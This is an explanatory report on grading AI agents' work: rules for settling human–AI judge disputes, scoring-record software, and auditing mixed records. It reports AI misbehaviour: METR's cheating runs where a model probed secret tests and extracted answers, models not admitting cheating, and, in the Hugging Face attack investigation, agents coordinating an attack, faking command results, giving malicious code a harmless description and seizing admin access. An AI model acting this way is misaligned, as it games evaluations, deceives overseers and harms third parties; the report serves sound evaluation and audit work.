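When the accountant and the AI judge disagree about a report, the company must still make a single decision about it. In the running example, the accountant fails 20 reports that the judge passes, and passes three that the judge fails. Depending on the rule for settling these 23 cases, the published pass rate can be anywhere from 57% to 80% for the same reports and original grades.

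### Rules for choosing the grade that counts

The table shows the result of each rule on the 100 reports. It still counts the accountant's grades as correct, so the rule of always using her grade has no errors by definition.

| Rule | Pass rate | Bad reports passed | Good reports failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's grade wins | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| The AI judge's grade wins | 77% | 20 | 3 |
| The stricter grade wins | 57% | 0 | 3 |
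| The more lenient grade wins | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| Majority, with a second AI judge whose errors are independent | About 70% | About 10 | Almost none |
| Majority, with a second AI judge that makes the same errors | 77% | 20 | 3 |
| A senior reviewer settles disputes and is right 90% of the time | About 62% | About 2 | Almost none |
| The company reports both grades | 60% and 77% | No single decision | No single decision |

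Taking the stricter grade suits work where a bad result would do a lot of harm, and Wattamwar and colleagues did this when they combined a program with an AI judge. The rule becomes harsher with every evaluator the company adds. If each of five judges fails 5% of good reports, and their errors are independent, about 23% of good reports will get a fail from at least one judge.

The more lenient grade makes sense only if rejecting good work does much more harm than accepting bad work. Here it saves three good reports but lets through 20 bad ones, so wrongly rejecting a report would have to do almost seven times as much harm as wrongly accepting one. That is implausible for financial reports. It might be true for an agent that suggests ideas to a designer, who can ignore the bad ones.

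A majority needs a third vote, and the result depends on who casts it. If the company adds a second AI judge that makes the same mistakes as the first, the two judges outvote the accountant in all 23 disputes, and the company publishes the AI judge's result despite having paid for 100 human grades. Giving the third vote to the code check would be worse, because it tests something different from what the accountant and the AI judge assess. If the lines add up in every report, the check votes "pass" in every dispute and the pass rate rises to 80%.

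A senior reviewer reads 23 reports instead of 100, but she never sees a mistake that both evaluators made. The quarterly report would not have reached her if the human grader had been a bookkeeper who did not know the conversion policy.

Readers see the most when the company reports both grades, but it still needs one of the other rules to decide which reports to send out.

### How a scoring rule changed METR's result

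A rule can also determine the score when the evaluators agree on what the agent did. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In some runs it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the task's secret tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR published the result of three ways to score such runs:

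| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40 hours, so it does not cover the uncertainty about which scoring rule to use.

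A pass rate would have moved much less. Suppose the agent in the running example produced ten of its 60 good reports by copying a colleague's finished work. The pass rate is 50% if those reports count as failures, about 56% if the company discards them and 60% if they count as successes. METR instead fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, and finds the length where the curve falls to 50%. A few runs on the longest tasks can change that length a lot.

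None of the three rules is neutral. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the run left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR does not consider any of the three resulting numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, relying on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

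### Who identified the cheating

METR did not say in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol whether people or an AI found the cheating. It fully described the method it used at the time in its November 2025 report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An AI monitor based on GPT-5 read 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating. People reviewed those 27 and confirmed 14, which METR changed to failures. This lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, although it affected only about 4% of the runs.

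If METR used the same method for GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems likely, people made the final decisions and an AI monitor chose which runs they looked at. A cheating run that the monitor missed would have kept its passing grade. The monitor caught 95% of a set of known cheating cases from other models. It could do worse on new kinds of cheating, because the known cases were ones that somebody had already found.

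METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two ways to find suspicious runs before a person reviews them: looking for unusually high scores, and having another AI model read the transcripts. On one set of runs, the AI monitor found four real cases and the score check found three. Two of these cases were found by both methods, so five are known in total. If the methods miss cases independently, the total would be about 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so there is probably one case that neither method found. With such small numbers, this is only a rough guess.

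AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar combination of an AI monitor and human review in the institute's cybersecurity tests. AISI improved the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had identified, but still treats the resulting counts of cheating as a lower bound. Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit to cheating. They also described it as wrong less than half of the time.

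Reviews can also push a result in one direction. METR's search for cheating could only turn passes into failures. In a separate check on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving out those tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because nobody looked for similar faults in the successful runs.

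### Whether the human grade should always win

METR's figures support giving people the final say over an AI monitor. If METR had accepted every flag, it would have wrongly failed 13 runs, almost as many as it correctly failed. In a separate check for deliberate underperformance by the model, the monitor flagged seven runs and people rejected all seven flags. METR used the monitor as a first filter, so false alarms mattered less than missed cases. An AI judge meant to give final grades could be more accurate.

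Expertise is the other practical reason, as the accountant's knowledge of the conversion policy shows.

Accountability is a separate reason to give a person the final say, and it would remain even if the AI judge were more accurate. If a misleading report reaches investors, the company needs someone who had the authority to stop it and can explain why she did not. This works only if she had the time and material to decide for herself. If she approves grades the judge has already filled in, she takes the blame for decisions she barely made.

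There are also good reasons not to let a human's grade automatically override an AI's. For one of the business agents in Luo and Gao's comparison, the AI judge alone was right more often than people alone, so always siding with the human would have made the grades less accurate. People who worked with the judge did better than either alone, which suggests that a disagreement is a reason to look again.

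Even a good evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose the accountant is tired and passes five of the 40 bad reports, and the judge, whose errors are independent of hers, fails about half of those five. If her grade always wins, the company sends out five bad reports. If the stricter grade wins, it sends out two or three, but it also holds back three good ones. Human precedence was clearly best when she made no mistakes, but now the better rule depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

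People are also inconsistent. Im's two annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the questions about policy compliance. A rule that "the human wins" cannot settle a disagreement between two people. METR expects to lose some confidence in human review as models improve, because reviewers can already need to know the task well and read the code carefully to recognise a cheat.

A better rule is to let the question determine whose judgement takes precedence. The code check's result should settle whether the lines add up, unless someone finds a fault in the program. The accountant should decide whether the report follows the conversion policy. If the judge objects that the commentary leaves out a line of business, anyone can check the report, so it matters little who raised the objection.

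### Whether a label changes how people treat a grade

If readers trust a grade more when it is labelled "human", a wrong label affects how much they trust the grade as well as the statistics. The cleanest way to test this would be to show people the same grade of the same work, labelled "human" for half of them and "AI" for the other half.

The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues comes close, because only one of the assisted groups saw a note that the suggestions came from AI. The note did little to discourage people. However, the experiment compared an AI label with no label, and participants in the other assisted groups may have guessed where the suggestions came from.

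Labels did change the grades in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, but the evaluators were AI models, and the labels identified who produced the work, not who graded it. Neither study involved grading AI agents, so they cannot show how much weight an accountant or a manager would give to a label identifying an agent's grader as a human or an AI.

The company could run its own test with old disputes whose outcome no longer matters. For each one, it would show the senior reviewer both grades and attach the labels "human" and "AI" at random. If she decides on the merits, she should side with the grade labelled "human" about half the time. With only 23 disputes, she would have to choose that grade at least 17 times before chance became an unlikely explanation, so this test would detect only a strong preference. The company should tell her afterwards that the labels were random and keep the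 results out of the real record.

### How adjudication works

Adjudication is a documented procedure for settling a disagreement between evaluators. The senior reviewer who adjudicates should not have given either of the original grades. She needs the report, the transcript, the conversion policy and the reasons for both grades, preferably without being told who the evaluators were or whether they were human or AI. Hiding these details takes almost no effort, though she may still recognise an AI's writing style.

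For the quarterly report, one reason reads "rate stated" and the other reads "uses the rate of 8 July; policy requires 30 June". Both are true, but the reviewer can see from the policy that only the second determines whether the report is acceptable. She should write this down so that somebody adds the missing criterion to the rubric.

Sometimes the grading criteria do not settle a dispute. In one of METR's programming tasks, agents often wrongly assumed that the environment contained the solutions and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating because the models might have learned the behaviour by cheating in training, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether trying to read answers that do not exist is cheating. A procedure should let reviewers record that the criteria do not settle a case, because if they have to choose between pass and fail, the record will suggest more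 certainty than they had.

When the company then clarifies the criteria, it has to apply them to every affected report. Suppose the reviewer decides that any change above 10% needs an explanation. If the company corrects only the disputed reports, it will grade those by the new standard and the 77 undisputed ones by the old one. The reviewer should also see a random sample of the undisputed reports, for the same reason that reviewing only the judge's failures distorts a pass rate.

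The record needs to keep the original grades after a disagreement is settled or a grade is changed. Im could only check whether the settled disagreements had affected the result because the annotators' separate answers were still available.

### What remains in the record after a change

Suppose the record holds only the judge's pass for the quarterly report, and the accountant's fail now has to be added. Inspect, AISI's testing framework, offers several ways to do this. One is to rescore the whole log, for example with a program that imports the accountant's grades. AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that Inspect adds the new scores beside the old ones by default, but replaces the old ones in overwrite mode. Inspect normally writes the result to a new file with "-scored" in its name, so the old scores remain in the original file even after an overwrite, unless the user chooses to replace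 that file too, which is a separate setting.

Appending a new score preserves both grades but can leave the wrong one as the headline result. According to UK AISI, a task can specify the metric that best summarises its result; otherwise, Inspect uses the first metric of the first score. If the task specifies no metric and the judge's score comes first in the log, a list of results will still show 77% after the company adds the accountant's 60%.

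The other way is to edit a single score. AISI's *Log Files* describes a history that keeps the original value and every later one, along with who made each edit and why. Inspect also adds the edit to the log of events for that piece of work and recalculates the totals. A user who makes many edits can turn the recalculation off and run it once at the end. If the accountant's assistant enters all 23 corrections with recalculation off and forgets to run it afterward, the individual grades will show 60 passes but the total will still show 77%. The edits exist only in the computer's memory until the user saves the log.

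To discard a run in Inspect, a team can mark it as invalid and record an author and a reason. The function that reverses an invalidation does not accept an author or a reason. When Inspect next executes the set of evaluations, it automatically retries logs that contain invalid runs. If a team invalidates a run because the model cheated, the model therefore gets another attempt, which is a fourth scoring rule beyond the three that METR compared.

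MLflow users can update a grade or override it. An update changes the grade in place and is meant for fixing mistakes. An override creates a new grade with its own source and explanation, and keeps the old one but marks it as invalid. If somebody later deletes the override, the old grade becomes valid again. MLflow can also keep grades from several evaluators side by side. In the record of the quarterly report shown earlier, both verdicts are valid, and the record doesn't indicate which one counts.

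| Method | Current grade of the quarterly report | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, append | Pass and fail | Both grades |
| Inspect, overwrite in a new file | Fail | The judge's pass, from the original file |
| Inspect, overwrite in the original file | Fail | Only the fail |
| Inspect, edit | Fail | The earlier pass, who changed it and why |
| MLflow, separate grades | Pass and fail | Both grades and their sources |
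| MLflow, update | Fail | Only the fail and the new explanation |
| MLflow, override | Fail | Both grades, their sources and the explanation |
| MLflow, override and later deletion | Pass | Only the pass |

An override or an edit with a reason is best for a correction, and an overwrite or update should be used only for typing errors. In Inspect, the company also has to add the evaluator type to each edit itself.

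Software that always shows the latest grade also applies a precedence rule, even if nobody chose it. If the company reruns the judge every night and overwrites the scores, the next run erases the accountant's corrections and the pass rate returns to 77%.

An override can also mislead anyone who counts the grades afterwards. If the accountant overrides the judge in all 23 disputes, MLflow holds 123 grades. Counting all of them gives 80 passes, or 65%, instead of the correct 60% from counting only the valid ones. But if a team uses the same filter to measure the judge, it will see only the 77 AI grades that match the accountant's and conclude that the judge makes no mistakes.

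## How to audit a record that mixes human and AI judgements

Suppose an auditor receives the company's record for 1,000 quarterly reports. It holds 1,000 grades from the AI judge, 100 from the accountant and a published estimate that 60% of the reports are good. The auditor has to find out whether the named evaluators gave those grades and whether the grades are right. She can start with checks that need only the record, then move on to ones that need the original material, new human grades and access to the company's systems.

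The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how difficult this is on a large scale. OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts, mostly with AI readers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains what the AI readers did, what people checked and where the results could be wrong.

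### Missing and implausible tags

The auditor first counts the grades with no evaluator type, an unspecified type or the identifier "default". She then looks for combinations that make no sense, such as a `HUMAN` grade timestamped before the agent finished the report. She also checks whether the workload is plausible. If a report takes an hour to grade, 100 reports take two and a half working weeks, so 100 human grades from a single afternoon need an explanation.

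Several signs suggest that a program or an AI model produced a "human" grade, but each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Grades arrive faster than anyone could read the reports | The accountant read them on paper and entered the results later |
| Grades arrive at regular intervals or in one large batch | A nightly import from the company's accounting software |
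| Many grades have almost the same written reason | A list of standard reasons |
| Grades arrive at all hours | The software stores times in another time zone |
| The accountant never opened the report in the grading tool | She downloaded the files |
| Her grades nearly always match the judge's | The reports were easy to grade |

False alarms matter because most human grades are probably genuine. Suppose a script produced five of the accountant's 100 grades. If a test flags four of these and ten of the other 95, ten of its 14 flags are wrong. A flag is a good reason to ask the accountant how she works and have her explain a few grades, but it isn't enough to accuse her of anything.

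These signs also miss a lot. Wijk and colleagues tried to separate automatic log messages on the agents' board from the agents' other messages. They had an AI look for posts made at very regular intervals or in large batches, and they looked through a small random subset themselves. They expected the resulting list to be far from complete, because many agents had invented their own logging schemes. Someone could also disguise a script as a person by adding random delays and varying the wording. So even if a record's tags look plausible, that is weak evidence that they are true.

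### Results by evaluator and date

The auditor next calculates each evaluator's pass rate in each period. If the company assigned the work at random, differences among these rates suggest where to look first.

| Change between two periods | First explanation to check |
|---|---|
| The judge's rate falls from 77% to 67%, the accountant's stays at 60% | A new model, prompt or rubric behind the judge's name |
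| The accountant's rate rises from 60% to 75%, the judge's stays at 77% | She now sees the judge's verdicts, or somebody else grades under her name |
| Both rates fall, the judge's by a little less than half as much | The agent's work has become worse |
| Only the combined rate changes | The accountant grades a different share of the work |

Chance can produce the same patterns, especially in the human grades. If the accountant gives 50 grades in each period, her pass rate has to change by about 19 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a rise from 60% to 75% would not be enough. If the judge gives 500 grades in each period, a change of about five points is enough.

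The split cannot show which evaluator is right. It also can't detect a problem that was there from the start, because a judge that has always passed half of the bad reports has a steady pass rate.

### Reconstruction of selected grades

The auditor selects perhaps 20 grades, including some from each type of evaluator and some that the company later changed, and tries to establish what the evaluator saw, which criteria applied and how the evaluator reached the verdict. This shows whether the company stored enough information to explain its results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls missing context, such as the instructions, actions or outcomes, the most common obstacle to analysing logs.

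A code check should give the same result when rerun if the company kept the program and the files it tested. The accountant can use the reason she wrote down to explain her grade, though after several months she may be reconstructing her reasoning rather than remembering it. The auditor needs the AI judge's complete configuration to reconstruct an AI grade.

Even specialists leave gaps in their records. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give a worked example of using an AI model to look for refusals in agents' transcripts. They name GPT-5 as the model they validated, but their next sentence gives the accuracy of Sonnet 4. This may be a slip in an otherwise careful guide, but a reader cannot tell which model achieved the result. Wijk and colleagues used a GPT-5.6 Terra classifier to sort messages by topic and did not have time to inspect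 exactly what context it had received. They also mention some early searches that they "no longer recall".

### Judges that no longer exist

Once a provider withdraws a commercial model, its customers usually can't run the judge again because they have no copy of the model. A company that uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can avoid this by keeping the files. Even with the same model, a second run may give a different verdict, so a single mismatch does not show that the recorded grade is false.

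Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had written, but could not test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

To prepare for the loss of a judge, the company should store:

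- the full judge configuration, with the actual text of the prompt and the material, not only a hash;
- the judge's complete answer, including its reason;
- several verdicts from the judge on each report in a fixed, human-graded set.

With the first two, the auditor can give the same material to a person or a newer judge and check whether the old verdict was reasonable. For most purposes, this is more useful than knowing whether the old judge would pass the report again. The fixed set shows how accurate and consistent the old judge was while it was still running.

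A newer judge's disagreement with the recorded judgements is not evidence of tampering. Suppose the old judge failed 20 of 40 bad reports and its successor fails 30 of the same 40. The two must disagree on at least ten reports, even if nobody has altered the record.

### Blind re-grading of a random sample

To estimate how many grades are wrong, which the earlier checks don't show, the auditor draws a random sample of the graded work and has a qualified person grade it again without seeing the recorded grade, the reason for it or who gave it. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people who check an AI's findings also not know what result the researcher expects.

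The errors a new grader can find depend on the materials she is given. With only the original rubric, she can check whether the evaluator applied it correctly. She also needs the conversion policy to check whether the grade is right. The judge applied the rubric correctly to the report with the wrong exchange rate, so a grader without the policy would not discover that the grade was wrong.

If she checks 60 grades and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the error rate $p$ at which a sample of 60 would contain no errors only 5% of the time:

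$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

If an auditor checks a random sample of 60 grades and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of all the grades are wrong. When a sample has no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a limit of 1% would require about 300 grades without an error. One error in the 60 would raise the limit to almost 8%.

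A limit of 5% still allows up to 55 wrong grades in a record of 1,100. If somebody had falsified 1% of the grades, a sample of 60 would miss all of them more than half of the time. The limit also applies only to the group the auditor sampled. Sixty grades from the whole record would include only five or six from the accountant, so the auditor needs 60 from each evaluator to check both. About 14 of the judge's 60 grades would be wrong, so its result would be far from clean.

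Re-grading can also help detect hidden use of AI. Suppose the accountant had secretly followed the AI judge on 15 of the 20 bad reports it passed. In a sample of 60 of her grades, the new grader would change about nine passes to fails, and the judge would have passed all nine reports. If tiredness had caused her errors, the judge would probably have failed about half of those nine reports, because it fails half of the bad reports. The chance that it would pass all nine is about 1 in 500.

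The pattern still would not prove that she used AI, because a person who did not know the conversion policy would miss many of the same reports.

### How AI and people shared the reading after the Hugging Face attack

Re-grading by hand may be impossible if the transcripts are long. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had acknowledged that fully investigating such an incident could take weeks or months.

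The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often directed others. Twelve searches covered all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. The AI listed relevant passages, explained them and usually rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

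| Task | What the AI did | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Finding important behaviour in the transcripts | Searched every transcript | Selected passages, mostly ones the AI had found, and some random ones |
| Sorting the message board's contents | Wrote most of the detailed sorting rules | Samples of what the rules included and left out, but not every rule |
| Estimating when each action took place | Helped build the method | Some of the extracted times, and 20 estimates against OpenAI's exact times |

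In the 20 comparisons, the estimated times were off by a few seconds where the transcript contained a time, and by a few minutes for actions between recorded times. The investigators warn that some estimates could be off by hours where a transcript contained few times. For two of the twelve searches, on joint projects and team structures, they did not have time to read and use much of the AI's analysis.

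They also describe mistakes they took some time to notice. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the fake command results that agents had inserted into their own transcripts. A later search found them in at least 96 transcripts but also missed some cases.

Errors of judgement were harder to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with the harmless description "isolated diagnostics", and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that the AI readers had lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack,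 accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no specific lies but were not confident they would have.

This affects how much weight to give the report's best-known number, the estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack. The estimate is an AI judgement from one of the AI searches, and Wijk and colleagues give no human-measured error rate for it. People could check part of it with fairly little work. If they read the cited passages for 60 of the 700 agents, chosen at random, and confirmed every one, at most about 5% of the 700 would be wrongly included. Finding agents that the search missed would take much more work, because somebody would have to read whole transcripts.

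The choice of transcripts mattered as much as how they were read. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the break-in. When they and OpenAI traced random messages back to the agents that had written them, they found that this set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

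To test the larger set, an AI agent looked for the origin of 100 random messages. It found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of another six. The investigators conclude that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. With one message in 100 untraced, the 95% upper confidence limit for the untraced share is 4.7%, so the sample alone supports "over 95%" but not "well over". The result also depends on whether the AI identified the authors correctly.

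### Guidance on reading logs with AI

Dubois and colleagues come from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and several other organisations. Their guide gives seven steps: define the purpose, collect the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automatic method of finding patterns in logs, whether a fixed program or an AI model.

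Auditors should read some transcripts first, because they may not know in advance what to search for. In one case study, the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. After reading a sample by hand, then checking message counts, researchers found that one model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. Its pass rate counted these refusals as failures, although they were weak evidence of its ability. The researchers later used an AI model to label individual messages and, for readability, treated those labels as accurate. They recommended that future work validate such labels and use a stricter procedure for manual reading.

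The later guide gives details of much of this procedure. People label a validation sample that covers every category and includes uncertain cases. If the scanner reports only what it finds, they also read transcripts in which it found nothing. The guide recommends making the scanner cite the passage behind each finding, because scanners sometimes report things that are not there. The company has to validate the scanner again if it changes the model. Wijk and colleagues describe spot checks for their twelve searches rather than a human-labelled validation set of this kind.

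Dubois and colleagues leave the sample size as an open question. In their own example, they decided to label a quarter of the data. One researcher did all the labelling because identifying refusals is fairly objective. For qualities such as tone or harmfulness, they recommend several labellers.

### The evaluators' independence from the developer

The auditor also needs to know who paid the evaluators, who chose the material and who could change the conclusions before publication. If the accountant reports to the manager whose bonus depends on the agent's success, she has a reason to be lenient. If the agent and the judge run on models from the same developer, the judge may show self-preference. Either fact is a good reason to re-grade more of the work, though neither shows that any grade is wrong.

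Chen and colleagues add access to models and freedom from retaliation to the conditions for independence. The Hugging Face investigation met some of these conditions better than others:

- METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. It supplied transcripts and messages on request, but the investigators had no direct access to its systems.
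- OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

The investigators also disclose that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version on the online forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted access and editorial independence like those of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

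OpenAI published its own report on the same day. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, but Wijk and colleagues did not see the report in advance or check its claims. The two reports' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the investigators had worked from separate data.

### What signatures and append-only logs prove

An edit history, like the one in Inspect, is useful for honest corrections. But somebody with full access to the files may be able to change a grade and its history together. An append-only log makes this harder to hide. In a common design, each entry includes a hash that a program calculates from the new entry and the previous hash:

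$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the entry and $H$ is the hash function. If somebody changes the accountant's fail to a pass in entry 40, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. The company must regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor. Otherwise an administrator could change the entry, recalculate all the later hashes and leave no trace.

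An evaluator digitally signs an entry with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed the entry and that nobody has changed the entry since. The signature does not show who used the private key. The accountant could give the private key to an assistant or store it in a script that signs the AI judge's verdicts.

A valid signature shows which key signed a message, but not whether a person wrote it. In the Hugging Face incident, 19 agent identities on the message board published their own keys on 13 July and had signed 429 messages by the end of the day. No person wrote any of these messages, so an auditor who accepted a valid signature as proof of a human evaluator would have misattributed all 429.

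A log can also accurately record false information. In one transcript, a command should have returned "REAL", but the agent had interfered with the system that ran it, and the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" instead. A hash calculated afterwards would only prove that nobody had since changed the fake result. About 7% of the transcripts contained fake results, although all those the investigators found were small, easily recognised tests.

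The log may also be missing entries. If the company reruns the judge until it passes a report and stores only the last verdict, the log will be misleading even though no entry in it was altered. The auditor can look for missing grades by comparing the log with a separate source, such as the provider's bill for the judge or the accountant's timesheets. Wijk and colleagues similarly used the message board to look for missing transcripts.

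The company should keep the log where neither the agent nor its evaluators can change it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but never saw one succeed. They still could not rule out changes, because agents had gained administrator access to part of the system by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July.

### Naming evaluators and protecting them

An auditor wants to know exactly who gave each grade, but evaluators may have good reasons to keep their names out of a record that the developer and its customers can read. A freelance expert who gives a client's agent a failing grade may lose future work, and a manager could use the timestamps on an employee's grades to monitor how fast she works. If evaluators expect trouble for giving low grades, their grades become less reliable.

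Stable pseudonyms solve much of this problem. The company replaces "l.brandt@example.com" with "accountant-03" on all her grades. The auditor can still see whether one accountant passes nearly everything, or whether her grades changed on a particular date. The public entry can give her profession, training and relationship to the developer. Somebody outside the project keeps the list that links pseudonyms to names.

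The auditor needs to inspect the list that matches pseudonyms to people, at least for a sample. Without this check, one person could grade the same reports under two pseudonyms, and the company would report her agreement with herself as agreement between two experts. A pseudonym could also belong to a script. Contracts, payment records and a short conversation with the evaluator can confirm that she exists and did grading work, but not that she made every judgement herself.

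Pseudonyms protect people less in small teams. If the company has only one accountant with experience of foreign subsidiaries, that description identifies her. The company can publish broader descriptions and dates without times, and let only the auditor see the details.

Append-only logs also make it difficult to delete an evaluator's name, which a company may later have to do. If the log identifies evaluators only by pseudonym, the company can delete the link between the pseudonym and the name without changing the grades or hashes. The auditor can then no longer trace those grades to a person, so the company should complete any identity checks first.

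### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

The EU AI Act's logging rule covers the operation of high-risk AI systems, not records of grades in general. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The page lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. An agent that writes internal financial reports is probably not a high-risk system.

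Logs kept under Article 12 of the EU AI Act have to help identify risks and support monitoring after the system is in use. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act does not specify which data to record, so the choice depends on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. Article 12 has no general requirement to record whether a human, an AI judge or a program evaluated an output.

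The European Commission's *Article 12* comes close in one narrow case. For the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, which identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, it requires logs to identify the people who verified the results under Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight. That rule generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 12 does not require the log to show whether they saw an AI's verdict or relied on its summary. Article 14 also requires that people can effectively oversee all high-risk systems, but this is a different task from grading the systems' work.

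The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance closer to the subject. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on an initial draft, NIST AI 800-2, about automated tests of language models. A comment from Princeton quotes the draft as focusing on what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to other properties. Adoption is voluntary, so even if the guidance recommended recording whether an evaluator is human or AI, nobody would have to do it.

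NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes evaluations of agents from its scope, but notes that many of its practices still apply to them. It refers readers to NIST's draft and a METR protocol, among others. A company that buys evaluations should therefore not count on a law or standard to make the supplier disclose whether a human or an AI made each judgement. It can require this in the contract, along with the right to re-grade a sample.
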